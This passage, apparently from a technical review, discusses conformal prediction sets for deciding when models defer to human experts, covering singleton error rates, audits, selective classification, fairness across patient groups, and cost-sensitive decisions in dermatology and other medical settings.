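Many systems combine sets and deferral in the reverse order. They build a set for every case, then let the model decide if the set contains exactly one option and send the case to a person otherwise. In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues used this rule for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes several next actions, and conformal prediction discards the implausible ones. If one action remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which one to use.

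The guarantee in this design applies to the whole system. If the right action is in the set for 85% of instructions, and the person always picks it when it is there, the robot does the right thing at least 85% of the time. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrated on whole sequences of actions so that the guarantee would cover the complete task. But if 60% of instructions lead to singletons, the 15% of sets that omit the right action could all be among them, and the robot would then be wrong on 15 of every 60 actions it takes without asking, or 25%. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, mention the robot work among several designs that treat small sets as confident, and warn that coverage on the approved cases may be below the target.

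Mehrtens and colleagues make the same objection to medical imaging papers that try to raise a classifier's accuracy by using only its singletons. Their example is a two-label task, such as tumour or no tumour, with 90% coverage. One system might produce 80% correct singletons, 10% wrong singletons and 10% sets with both labels. Another might produce 10% wrong singletons and 90% sets with both labels. Both reach 90% coverage, but the first system's singletons are wrong 11% of the time and the second system's are always wrong.

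In the researchers' own skin images, prediction sets with a single label contained the correct label more often than the target required. The researchers object that the method doesn't guarantee this. Single-label sets tend to be accurate because networks tend to be right when they are confident, and a designer can use that confidence directly without building sets.

For tasks with two labels, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the error rate among singletons exactly. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so all other misses must come from singletons:

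error among singletons = (α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

If α is 5%, 1% of sets are empty, and 70% are singletons, then 5.7% of the singletons are wrong, which is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.70. A clinic can count empty sets and singletons without knowing any diagnoses, so it can estimate this error rate before the biopsy results come back.

The formula is exact only if the system makes small random adjustments for ties and recalibrates after every case. A clinic that calibrates only once has to replace α with the miss rate that its threshold actually produces. With 999 calibration cases and a coverage target of 95%, that rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and a change of that size moves the error among singletons by about one point. When there are more than two labels, larger sets can also miss the true label, so the formula gives only an upper limit on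 the error among singletons. In the clinic with 700 singletons, the limit is 50/700, or 7.1%, while the actual error rate is 1%.

### Checking what the singletons get wrong

The average error among singletons can itself conceal a problem. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, recommends fixing the thresholds and then counting results on a separate labelled "audit" set, by type of prediction set and true label. One of the examples is a toxicity test from the Tox21 collection of chemical compounds, with a separate threshold for each of the two outcomes. The published rates work out as follows for every 1,000 compounds:

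| Prediction set | Truly the common outcome | Truly the rare outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Common outcome only | 581 | 11 |
| Rare outcome only | 70 | 106 |
| Both | 201 | 31 |

Coverage is 91.9% overall and above 91% for each outcome, so a designer who checked coverage by true label would find nothing wrong. But 10.5% of all singletons are wrong, and the error rate is 40% among those that contain the rare outcome. The common outcome is nearly six times as frequent, so even a small share of its cases adds many errors to the "rare outcome only" row. If the rare outcome were melanoma, a clinic that acted on these singletons would treat 70 patients without the disease for every 106 with it.

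Jin and Ren report a more extreme case from earlier work on drug discovery by Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès. With α set to 1%, more than 30% of the compounds whose set contained only "active" were inactive. These are the compounds chemists follow up, so they would have met errors far more often than the coverage figure suggested.

An audit measures the rate of such errors with a known margin, though it does not prevent them. If seven out of 700 audited singletons are wrong, the true error rate is between about 0.4% and 2.1% with 95% confidence. The interval is valid if the clinic chose the rule, and which error rate to measure, before the audit. If the clinic instead tries 20 thresholds on the audit set and keeps the one with the fewest errors, the measured error rate will probably be too low.

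Such an audit matters more if a designer tries to produce singletons. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces a score that trades off average set size against the number of singletons while keeping the coverage guarantee. Under the automation rule, more singletons would mean fewer lesions for the dermatologist to review. But the method produces some of them by giving one label to cases that would otherwise have had two, and the coverage guarantee does not limit how often the model is wrong on those cases.

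### Guarantees for the cases the model keeps

Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification, in which the model answers only if its confidence in the top label reaches a cut-off. The designer picks an error limit for the answered cases and a small allowed probability that the procedure fails. The designer then starts with a high cut-off and lowers it step by step, stopping before an upper confidence bound on the error rate exceeds the limit. This bound is computed at each step from the labelled cases above the cut-off. The guarantee covers how often the model is wrong when no person checks its answer, which is the error rate that matters for automation.

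Certifying a low error rate takes many labelled cases. To be 95% sure that the error rate is at most 2%, a clinic needs 149 answered cases even if the model gets all of them right, and for 1% it needs 299. Only cases above the cut-off count, so a very strict cut-off can be harder to certify than a moderate one. Mehrtens and colleagues found this with skin and tumour images. The accuracy they could guarantee rose at first as the model answered fewer cases, then fell when too few were left. They could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images of tumour tissue than with 1,000.

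The limit also applies to all answered cases together, so a clinic worried about false melanoma diagnoses would need a separate cut-off for answers of "melanoma", with enough labelled cases to certify it.

Another approach keeps the sets but recalibrates them for the selected cases. Ordinary calibration fails when the selected cases are those that got singletons, because it compares them with all the calibration cases, including those that did not get one. D-CP avoids this mismatch by removing the calibration cases that its policy would defer. The same filtering does not quite work for singletons, because the threshold that decides which cases get one was computed from the calibration labels.

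Jin and Ren solve this by swapping cases. For a selected lesion and a possible diagnosis, their method swaps the lesion with each calibration case in turn and checks whether the calibration case would have been selected in its place. The calibration cases that pass this check form a reference set, and the method computes the new threshold from that set alone. Coverage among selected cases is then at least 1 − α, and without ties it exceeds 1 − α by at most the average of 1 / (size of the reference set + 1). The proof requires exchangeable cases and a selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases. The rule can be quite complicated, such as choosing the patients who fit within a budget.

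A test of the new method used records of intensive care patients and predicted a range for each patient's length of stay. Among patients selected because their range was at most five days wide, ordinary ranges contained the true length of stay too rarely. The new method restored coverage by widening the ranges.

Widening the sets to reach a coverage target doesn't guarantee that coverage for the cases a model decides alone. Suppose 700 lesions receive singletons, 630 of them correct, and the clinic wants 95% coverage. The recalibrated sets must contain the truth for 665 lesions, so some gain a second label. Perhaps 500 are still singletons, and the clinic lets the model decide those. The guarantee applies to all 700 lesions together, so accuracy among the 500 can fall below 95%. The model could be right on 480 of them (96%) or as few as 465 (93%), as long as enough of the two-label sets contain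 the truth to bring the total to 665. Selective classification is better for a clinic that wants the model to act alone, while recalibrated sets suit a clinic where a doctor will read every selected case.

*Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) targets a slightly different quantity, the expected share of selected cases whose sets miss the truth. Jin and Ren point out that this share counts as zero when no case is selected. With a single new patient, any ordinary conformal set therefore meets the target, even if it always misses the truth when the patient is selected. The measure suits a chemist testing hundreds of compounds at once better than a doctor with one patient.

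### Using the set to choose an expert

When a case goes to a person, the prediction set can help determine which one. Learned deferral to several experts usually requires every expert to label the same large training set, and the system must be retrained when the staff changes. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, replace this training with a lookup of each expert's past answers. If the prediction set has one label, the model answers. If it has several, the system considers only past cases where both the expert's answer and the true label are in the set, and picks the expert with the highest accuracy on those cases.

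The system can choose a dermatologist who is poor at recognizing conditions outside the set. The larger the set, the closer this comes to choosing the best doctor overall. Adding a doctor requires only a sample of their past answers.

Bary and colleagues tested the method on photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion, using three different networks and nine simulated doctors.

| | Accuracy | Lesions sent to a doctor | Labels needed from each doctor |
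|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 81–84% | None | None |
| Best single doctor | 81% | All | None |
| Best trained deferral method | 89–90% | 7–15% | 8,000 |
| Choice based on the set | 90–91% | 32–39% | 840 |

The new method matched the best trained one with about a tenth of the labels and was ready in about four seconds, rather than 13 minutes or more. But it sent at least twice as many lesions to doctors. Bary and colleagues attribute this to the trained method's better classifier, which had 50 more rounds of training. A clinic with few labelled cases and plenty of staff time might accept the extra work. The trained method would suit a clinic that wants to reduce its dermatologists' workload and can get enough labels.

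The balance of work was reversed on small photographs in ten categories, where the answers came from or imitated real people. The trained methods sent every image to a person, while the new method sent 49% to 64%. The new method's accuracy was 99.2% to 99.5%, slightly below the best rival's 99.6%. It used 1,500 labels per person, and the strongest trained method needed somewhere between 11,000 and 26,000, depending on the version, to beat it reliably.

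The method lets the model answer when its prediction set is a singleton, meaning it contains only one label. It chooses α by measuring the whole system's accuracy on 700 labelled cases, rather than relying on coverage to keep the singletons accurate. This protects average accuracy, but a clinic would still have to audit the singletons for each diagnosis.

The way it scores experts is more questionable. Suppose a dermatologist diagnosed 60 of 100 moles and melanomas correctly, confused the two five times, and gave some other diagnosis for 35. The method ignores the 35 and scores this dermatologist at 60/65, or 92%. A colleague who got 80 right and confused the two 20 times scores 80%. The method picks the first dermatologist, who will be right less often if free to give any diagnosis. The score makes sense if the chosen expert has to answer from the set, but the experiments used answers from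 real or simulated people who had never been shown a set.

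## Unequal benefits across groups

Most of the accuracy figures so far are averages over everyone a system serves, and an average can rise while one group gains little or nothing. For example, a model trained mainly on photographs of lighter skin will probably make less confident predictions about lesions on darker skin. Its prediction sets for patients with darker skin will then be larger, omit the right diagnosis more often, or both, so they will help the dermatologist less with those patients.

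### Equal coverage or equal length

Equalized coverage means that the sets contain the true label equally often in every group. Romano, Barber and colleagues proposed it as a fairness standard in *With Malice Towards None* (2019), and the usual method is to compute a separate threshold for each group. Equalized set size means that the sets contain the same number of labels, on average, in every group.

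Suppose a clinic sees 800 patients with lighter skin and 200 with darker skin. The table gives invented results for three ways of setting the thresholds.

| Rule | Lighter skin: coverage | Lighter skin: average labels | Darker skin: coverage | Darker skin: average labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 92.5% | 1.4 | 80% | 1.8 |
| Equalized coverage | 90% | 1.3 | 90% | 2.8 |
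| Equalized set size | 94% | 1.5 | 74% | 1.5 |

With a fixed model and score, the clinic can raise coverage for patients with darker skin only by raising their threshold, which adds wrong labels to their lists along with right ones. In this example, covering 20 more of these patients lengthens their lists by one label on average.

Under each rule, the sets omit the right diagnosis for 100 of the 1,000 patients. Patients with darker skin account for 40 of these omissions with a single threshold, 20 with equalized coverage and 52 with equalized set size. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that coverage and set size generally cannot both be equal across groups that differ in difficulty. The choice of threshold only determines whether the difference appears in coverage or in set size.

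The group with low coverage is not always a minority. In data from a US survey of medical spending, Romano and colleagues found that an ordinary conformal method's coverage was below the target for white people and above it for non-white people.

### Trials with 600 people

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, published in 2025 by the team that had compared sets with top-3 lists, tested how both kinds of inequality affect people's decisions. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks:

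- **Photographs:** participants saw a picture of a person for one second and chose among 20 occupations. The groups were apparent ages: under 25, 25 to 65, over 65, and unknown.
- **Biographies:** participants read a short text and chose among ten occupations. The groups were women and men, identified by their pronouns.
- **Voices:** participants heard an actor speak and chose among eight emotions. The groups were female and male actors.

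The groups are therefore the people in the cases, not the participants. Each task had four arms of 50 participants. One arm had no aid, one saw ordinary conformal sets, and one saw conformal sets with equalized coverage. The fourth saw sets containing every label above a fixed probability cut-off. These work much like conformal sets with the plain score but have no formal guarantee. The target coverage was 90% for all three kinds of set. After 20 practice cases, participants judged 50 more. They could choose any label and learned the right answer after each case.

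The researchers measured gains with odds ratios. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio is the odds with an aid divided by the odds without it. For someone who is right 60% of the time unaided, an odds ratio of 1.37 means being right about 67% of the time with the aid. They accounted for repeated answers from each participant and for case difficulty. An asterisk marks a gain significant at the 5% level.

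| Group | Fixed cut-off | Ordinary conformal sets | Equalized coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: under 25 | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37* |
| Photographs: 25 to 65 | 1.12 | 1.20* | 1.19 |
| Photographs: over 65 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs: age unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies: women | 1.91* | 1.46* | 1.91* |
| Biographies: men | 1.42* | 1.63* | 1.44* |
| Voices: women | 1.32* | 1.34* | 1.43* |
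| Voices: men | 1.30* | 1.36* | 1.12 |

Equalizing coverage made the gains less equal on all three tasks. For the photographs, the difference in accuracy gain between the most-helped and least-helped age groups grew from 3.2 percentage points with ordinary sets to 6.3. For the biographies, equalizing coverage also shifted the larger gain from men to women.

The evidence about individual groups is weaker than the evidence for the pattern across tasks. The significance tests compare each group's odds with those of unaided participants, but do not test whether two groups' gains differ or whether equalized coverage made the difference larger. People over 65 appeared in only 6.5% of the test photographs, so participants in each arm gave about 160 answers about them. The researchers also reused ten fixed selections of 50 photographs, so those answers concerned only about 30 photographs. The apparent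 harm to this group could easily be due to chance.

### Did set length cause the inequality?

The next table compares the largest gaps between groups in coverage and average set length with the inequality in gains, measured as the highest odds ratio divided by the lowest. A value of 1 means equal gains.

| Task | Kind of set | Coverage gap | Length gap | Inequality in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
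| Photographs | Fixed cut-off | 5.8 points | 1.10 labels | 1.11 |
| Photographs | Ordinary | 11.4 points | 0.75 labels | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Equalized coverage | 2.6 points | 3.16 labels | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Fixed cut-off | 3.3 points | 0.01 labels | 1.34 |
| Biographies | Ordinary | 2.7 points | 0.03 labels | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equalized coverage | 0.0 points | 0.43 labels | 1.33 |
| Voices | Fixed cut-off | 2.8 points | 0.12 labels | 1.02 |
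| Voices | Ordinary | 3.9 points | 0.07 labels | 1.01 |
| Voices | Equalized coverage | 0.6 points | 0.71 labels | 1.28 |

The researchers found no clear link between coverage gaps and unequal gains. Unequal gains correlated strongly with differences in set length, and also correlated with differences in how often groups received singletons. This fits their earlier trial, in which people were most accurate with singletons. They recommend that designers equalize set length or the share of singletons instead of coverage.

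Two results do not fit this explanation well. On the biographies, the fixed cut-off gave men and women sets of almost the same length, yet the gains were as unequal as with equalized coverage. On the photographs, it produced a larger length gap than ordinary sets but more equal gains. (The researchers' own correlation compares the lengths for the most-helped and least-helped groups, which are not always the groups with the longest and shortest sets.)

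No trial arm deliberately equalized set length across groups. The nearly equal lengths on the biographies and voices came from methods that ignored groups. The trials are therefore good evidence against assuming that equal coverage gives equal benefits, but weaker evidence for equalizing length.

### When shorter sets mean missed diseases

In the invented clinic, equalizing set size leaves out the right diagnosis for 26% of patients with darker skin and 6% of those with lighter skin. Under strict use, the dermatologist could then be right about at most 74% of patients with darker skin. If the dermatologist picks the right diagnosis from these short sets 95% of the time when it is there, accuracy for this group is about 70%. The longer sets with 90% coverage would do better if the dermatologist picked the right diagnosis more than about 78% of the time when it was there.

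Participants in the trials could answer outside the set, and when a set omitted the correct answer, the worst result was a mislabeled occupation or emotion. A clinic that uses sets to rule out dangerous diseases has more reason to protect coverage, even if this makes some patients' sets harder to use.

Equal gains are also only one notion of fairness. Suppose the dermatologist, without aid, is right about 75% of patients with lighter skin and 60% of those with darker skin. A gain of 8 points for both groups counts as equal but leaves the 15-point gap in place. If accuracy instead rises by 2 points for patients with lighter skin and 12 for those with darker skin, the gap shrinks to 5 points, but the gains count as unequal. A 5-point drop in accuracy for both groups would also count as equal.

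A designer may be able to reduce the conflict between equal coverage and equal set size before deciding which to favor. Gao and colleagues applied equalized coverage to the same photograph collection with the same classifier as the trial, and average set size differed between age groups by 0.83 labels, compared with 3.16 in the trial. They used nearly three times as many calibration images, cropped the pictures differently and chose other settings for the score, so equalized coverage alone cannot explain the trial's large gap. When they gave every group sets of 2.17 labels on average, coverage fell by 4.2 points for people of unknown age and rose by 2.6 points for people over 65. On the biographies, they used a stronger model whose sets averaged fewer than 1.03 labels for both men and women, so little trade-off between set size and coverage remained.

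### Later tests and methods

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, compared more methods by having language models make the decisions. The team included Jesse Cresswell, who led the 2025 trials, so this is not an independent replication. Equalized coverage again gave less equal gains than ordinary sets on all three tasks, but the size of the effect was often very different from that in the human trials. On the biographies, one group's odds ratio exceeded the other's by 12% with ordinary sets and 33% with equalized coverage when people decided, but by 6.9% and 8.1% when a language model did. The direction of the effect would also match on all three tasks by chance one time in eight. The researchers present the method as a cheap first check, not a replacement for human trials.

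Across the five methods they tested, smaller length gaps went with more equal gains on every task, while smaller coverage gaps went with less equal gains. They favor a method that sorts labels into clusters of similar difficulty and computes a threshold for each cluster. The same thresholds apply to everyone, so the method does not require knowing a patient's group. Gauthier and colleagues' method, which limits set length, gave the most equal gains on the photographs and biographies, but it improved accuracy less than the other methods did, which may partly explain why its gains were more equal.

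Equalizing coverage also affects who receives human review. In *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025), Tasar studied two-label tasks in which the model decides the singletons and a person reviews the rest. On all six datasets, using a separate threshold for each group widened the difference in review rates between groups. On a small German credit dataset, this difference grew from 6 to 25 percentage points. The coverage gap also grew, from 3.5 to 5.7 points, because each group had too few calibration cases for a stable threshold.

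More review can protect people from the model's mistakes, but it can also delay their loans or treatment. In the main experiments, Tasar simulated reviewers who were equally accurate for every group, so those results cannot show whether the extra review would help. Tasar also points out that separate thresholds require the system to know each new person's group, which the law may restrict in areas such as credit. Equalizing set length with a threshold for each group has the same drawback.

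Some newer methods still aim for equal coverage. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) searches for groups with low coverage, builds extra sets from those groups' calibration cases, and combines them with the ordinary set. This can only enlarge the final set, so the concern about unequal benefits remains. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites the human trials as a reason to look beyond equal coverage. It applies a standard for individuals, under which changing only a person's protected characteristic, such as gender, should not change how the system treats them.

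### Checks by group

A designer should first measure coverage in each group on labelled cases not used for calibration. If a clinic checks 20 groups of 100 cases each and true coverage is 90% in every group, the lowest measured coverage will typically be about 84%. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) gives lower bounds on coverage that hold for many groups at once, so a clinic can look for the worst group without mistaking chance variation for a real shortfall.

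The next check is to compare average set length, the share of singletons and the share of cases sent to a person across groups, which doesn't require confirmed diagnoses. The designer should also compare groups within each type of case. Suppose sets for patients with darker skin average 1.2 labels on easy lesions and 3.0 on hard ones, while sets for patients with lighter skin average 1.1 and 2.8. If 80% of the first group's lesions are easy but only 40% of the second's are, the overall averages are 1.56 and 2.12. Patients with darker skin then appear to get shorter sets, even though their sets are longer for both types of lesion.

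Coverage can differ within groups too. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) equalized overall coverage between men and women on the biographies, but within one occupation, the gap was still 16.1 points. They reduced the largest such gap to 9.0 points by adjusting the scores for each combination of gender and occupation before calibrating by gender. This increased the average set size by only 0.012 labels.

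The designer also has to measure human accuracy in each group with and without the sets, and report the final accuracy as well as the gain. At an accuracy of about 70%, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between two groups' gains takes roughly 2,600 answers per group with the sets and as many without. Few clinics could collect that many. Detecting a 10-point fall in accuracy within one group takes only about 330 answers with the sets and as many without, so a clinic can at least check whether the sets seriously reduce accuracy in its smaller groups.

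## Acting on a set when errors differ in cost

All errors lower accuracy equally, but sending a patient home with a melanoma does more harm than removing a harmless mole. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to treating a healthy patient, 20 to leaving a melanoma untreated, and 0 to every other outcome. It can then make sense for the doctor to treat a lesion that is probably harmless rather than wait.

Suppose treating a harmless lesion has a cost of 1 and waiting on a melanoma has a cost of 20. If a lesion has a 2% chance of being a melanoma and is otherwise harmless, the expected cost is 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 for treating and 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 for waiting, so a doctor who wants the lowest average cost should wait. If p is the probability of melanoma, the two expected costs are equal when 1 − p = 20p, which gives p = 1/21, or about 4.8%. The doctor should wait when p is below this threshold and treat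 when it is above.

A prediction set for the same lesion might be "mole, melanoma". A doctor who guards against the worst diagnosis in the set would treat, because treating a mole has a cost of 1 and leaving a melanoma untreated has a cost of 20. Over 1,000 such lesions, this doctor would treat 980 healthy patients, at a total cost of 980, to avoid a total cost of 400 from 20 untreated melanomas.

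A prediction set does not show how likely each of its labels is. The set "mole, melanoma" could describe a lesion with a 2% chance of melanoma or one with a 40% chance, so nobody can tell from the set alone which action has the lower average cost. Hullman and colleagues object to prediction sets for this reason. They argue that a rational person who knows the costs can work out the best action from the model's probabilities if these are calibrated, meaning that they match how often each label is true.

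### What people might infer from a set

Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies for using a set, which can lead to very different beliefs. Lesion B has the set "mole, melanoma", built for 90% coverage. In the clinic's usual mix of lesions, 81% are moles and 9% are melanomas. A doctor who relies on the set could reach any of these conclusions:

| Strategy | Inferred chance of melanoma |
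|---|---|
| Ignore the set and use the clinic's overall rates | 9% |
| Full Bayesian updating | 31% |
| Check prior beliefs against the set | 9% |
| Spread belief evenly over the set | 50% |
| Guard against the worst member | None needed |

Full Bayesian updating requires knowing how often each diagnosis is correct when the model produces this exact set. In this clinic, only lesions like B get the set "mole, melanoma", and 31% of them are melanomas. No strategy based on the set alone does better on average than full updating. But 20 diagnoses can form more than a million sets, so nobody could learn all these rates from experience. A doctor who knew exactly how photographs relate to diagnoses could get the same information from the photograph and would not need the set.

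Some participants in the ImageNet experiment by Zhang and colleagues reported choosing an answer first and then checking whether the set contained it. In the formal version of this strategy, the doctor assigns 90% of the total belief to the listed diagnoses, in proportion to their prior probabilities, and 10% to the others. Moles and melanomas already made up 90% of the clinic's lesions, so the doctor's beliefs do not change, although the set should have more than tripled the estimated chance of melanoma. The doctor also mistakes average coverage for the probability in a single case.

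Spreading belief evenly gives each listed diagnosis the same probability and every other diagnosis none. For lesion B, this exaggerates the chance of melanoma and ignores basal cell carcinoma, which has a probability of 6%. With a 40% cut-off for treatment, a doctor using this strategy would treat lesion B, whereas a doctor using full Bayesian updating would wait.

Hullman and colleagues point out that strategies other than full Bayesian updating can do worse than ignoring the set, depending on the task. A set may still help someone who has no time to consider every label. If checking each diagnosis takes effort, a rational person may check only a few, and the set can help them choose which.

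### Ruling conditions in or out

In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) proposed that clinicians could use sets to rule conditions in or out. They made this suggestion after interviewing two radiologists, a neurologist and a clinical fellow about their work. The interviews do not show how clinicians behave when they have a set.

A doctor needs to rule out a bleed in the brain before giving a clot-dissolving drug to a patient with a suspected stroke, because the drug would make a bleed worse. Ruling in matters in a crowded emergency department, where staff want to send healthy patients home and keep anyone who may have a serious condition.

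Ordinary coverage gives weak protection against the most serious errors. If 10 of 100 patients with a suspected stroke have a bleed, sets with 95% coverage could omit the correct diagnosis for five patients, all of whom have bleeds. A separate threshold for bleeds with 99% coverage would limit such omissions to about 1 in 100 patients with a bleed, but other patients' sets would include "bleed" more often.

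The interviews also suggest why some clinicians might prefer sets to probabilities. One radiologist advised designers, "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%", and wanted categories such as "highly confident" or "uncertain" instead. But someone still has to choose the cut-offs, and the right ones depend on how serious each kind of error is.

### The case for the worst-case rule

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives the main theoretical defence of sets. The defence concerns people who want a good result with high probability, even if this makes the average result worse. Hullman and colleagues discuss it in their paper, which appeared a month later.

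They measure results by utility, which is higher for better outcomes. In the melanoma example, utility is minus the cost. For each patient x, the decision-maker chooses an action a(x) and states a utility certificate ν(x), the level of utility that the action should achieve. The certificates must satisfy

P(utility of a(X) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

and the aim is to make the average certificate as high as possible. Finance uses a similar measure, called value at risk.

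Kiyani and colleagues prove two results. The first is about someone who knows only the prediction set and that the sets have marginal coverage of at least 1 − α. If α is below 0.5, this person should choose the action whose worst utility across the labels in the set is highest. No other rule gives a better average certificate in the least favorable population consistent with the coverage guarantee.

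The second result is more surprising. Even someone who knew the true probabilities could do no better by this standard than someone who applied the worst-case rule to well-designed sets. The main part of the proof is short:

1. Take the best possible policy, with its action and certificate for each patient.
2. For each patient, list every diagnosis for which the action achieves the certified utility.
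3. The certificates hold with probability at least 1 − α, so the lists contain the true diagnosis at least that often. They are therefore valid prediction sets.
4. The action achieves the certified utility for every diagnosis on the list. The worst-case rule will therefore choose this action or one whose worst result is at least as good.

A suitable set therefore contains everything this decision-maker needs, but whoever designs it must know the probabilities and the utilities. A colleague with different utilities may need a different set, even though both could use the same calibrated probabilities. The results also assume that the action doesn't change the predicted outcome. For example, treating a lesion doesn't change whether it is a melanoma.

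### Building sets from the costs

Ordinary conformal sets take no account of utilities. Kiyani and colleagues use them to build the sets, with a method called risk-averse calibration:

1. For a given case and coverage level t, use the model's probabilities to find the highest utility that each action achieves with probability at least t. Keep the action with the highest result.
2. Put into the set every label for which that action achieves at least this utility.
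3. Choose t for each case by maximising this utility plus β × t, where β is a reward for coverage and is the same for all cases.
4. Use calibration cases to find the smallest β that gives the sets enough coverage.

The sets keep the usual marginal guarantee, and better probabilities lead to better certificates.

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 lesions, each a mole or a melanoma, and knows the probabilities exactly. The method gives these sets and actions for two values of α:

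| Lesions | Chance of melanoma | α = 2% | α = 0.8% | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1% | Mole: wait | Mole: wait | Wait |
| 100 | 12% | Mole: wait | Mole, melanoma: treat | Treat |
| 100 | 40% | Mole, melanoma: treat | Mole, melanoma: treat | Treat |

With α = 2%, the sets may omit the true diagnosis for 20 lesions. The method waits on as many lesions as this limit allows, starting with the safest. It leaves 8 + 12 = 20 melanomas untreated and treats 60 healthy patients, for a total cost of 460. The probability rule treats everyone whose chance of melanoma is above 4.8%, for a total cost of 308. With α = 0.8%, the two approaches choose the same actions.

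In this example, the worst-case rule also applies a cut-off to the probability of melanoma, but its cut-off depends on α instead of the harm of a missed melanoma. Raising that harm from 20 to 200 would not change the action for any set, because waiting was already the worse choice whenever melanoma was in the set. Under the probability rule, the cut-off would fall to about 0.5% and the clinic would treat all 1,000 patients. A clinic that uses the worst-case rule therefore has to account for the size of the harm when it chooses α.

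Sets built this way may also make poor shortlists. If the possible diagnoses included dermatofibroma and seborrhoeic keratosis, both harmless, the set for a patient who should wait would include them however unlikely they were. The set for a patient who should be treated would contain every diagnosis, because the loss from treating never exceeds 1. A long set would therefore not mean that the model was especially unsure.

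### When the set leaves melanoma out

A set that contains only "mole" leads the worst-case rule to wait, whatever an untreated melanoma would cost. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, change the rule for people who care about expected cost. They suppose that the true label is outside the set with probability at most α, then find the highest expected cost consistent with this. For each action, it is

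worst cost inside the set + α × (worst cost outside − worst cost inside),

where the second term counts only when the worst cost outside is higher.

When the set is "mole", the worst-case expected cost is 1 for treating and α × 20 for waiting. With 98% coverage (α = 0.02), waiting comes to 0.40, so the doctor should wait. With 90% coverage (α = 0.10), it comes to 2, so the doctor should treat. Since the rule also treats whenever melanoma is in the set, a clinic with 90% coverage would treat every patient regardless of the set.

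The derivation assumes that coverage is at least 1 − α for each individual case, which no useful method can guarantee. With ordinary conformal sets, the chance of melanoma can exceed α even for a lesion whose set contains only "mole", so the calculated cost of waiting may be too low. Wang and Dobriban also build sets to suit their rule, and *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) adapts the rule for decisions made one after another.

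### Guarantees for each action and each disease

Utility certificates can also fail more often for some actions than for others. If 5% of patients have surgery and α is 5%, the certificates could fail for every surgical patient and hold for everyone else. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires coverage of at least 1 − α among the patients who receive each action.

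Calibrating for each action is harder than calibrating for fixed groups, because changing the sets changes which patients receive which action. One method calibrates a separate threshold for each action. In tests on two real datasets, it greatly reduced the miss rate for each action and kept utility competitive. The theory is weaker than before, because the sets still lead to a safe policy but a better safe policy may exist that no such set would produce.

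Even a guarantee for each action may do little for patients with melanoma. If a clinic tells 900 patients to wait and the sets may be wrong for 5% of them, the guarantee allows 45 errors. If only 40 of the clinic's patients have melanoma, it could tell all of them to wait and still meet the guarantee. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) therefore measure how often severe cases receive a harmful action, such as a melanoma being sent to routine follow-up. Their method adds a penalty for such errors when it builds the sets, then checks coverage and the error rate on separate labelled cases.

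On chest X-rays, this reduced errors on severe cases to 0.54%, from 4.68% with Wang and Dobriban's method. The average loss, based on penalties assigned to each combination of disease and action, rose from 0.391 to 1.181. Always choosing the safe action would have raised it to 2.935. A clinic would have to use figures like these to decide whether avoiding the errors was worth the extra tests and treatment.

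Such checks are difficult for rare diseases. In a test on skin images, Li and Yu found no harmful actions among 42 squamous cell carcinomas, yet could not certify an error rate below 5%. Their upper limit was 21.6% because they had to allow for testing many policies and several groups. Even a single test with 95% confidence would have given a limit of 6.9%.

### Private information and many labels

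Even calibrated probabilities can be wrong for a particular patient if the doctor has information the model wasn't given, such as the patient's history. Hullman and colleagues show that following the model's probability in such cases can lead to worse decisions than following the doctor's own information.

Sets are also less useful when the doctor has information the model lacks, while a probability at least gives the doctor a starting point. Suppose a photograph suggests a 2% chance of melanoma, and the patient reports a change that is five times as common with melanomas as with moles. If the photograph doesn't already reflect this change, the odds of melanoma rise from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of about 9%, so the doctor should treat. A set containing only "mole" doesn't show whether the original chance was 2% or 0.01%, and at 0.01% the same report would not justify treatment. In practice,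 doctors may struggle with this calculation, or count evidence twice when the photograph already shows it.

Hullman and colleagues say the ideal probability would combine the doctor's information with the model's. They expect full automation to produce the best decisions when the doctor has no extra information, though a clinic may keep a doctor in charge for liability reasons.

The more serious practical objection to probabilities is that they are hard to calibrate when there are many labels. Suppose a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest 10% and they sum to 100%. With two labels, there are 11 possible combinations. With five labels there are 1,001, and with 20 there are about 20 million. Full calibration would mean checking how often each label is true for every combination that occurs, which soon requires an unrealistic amount of data. Split conformal prediction needs only one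 threshold to meet its marginal guarantee.

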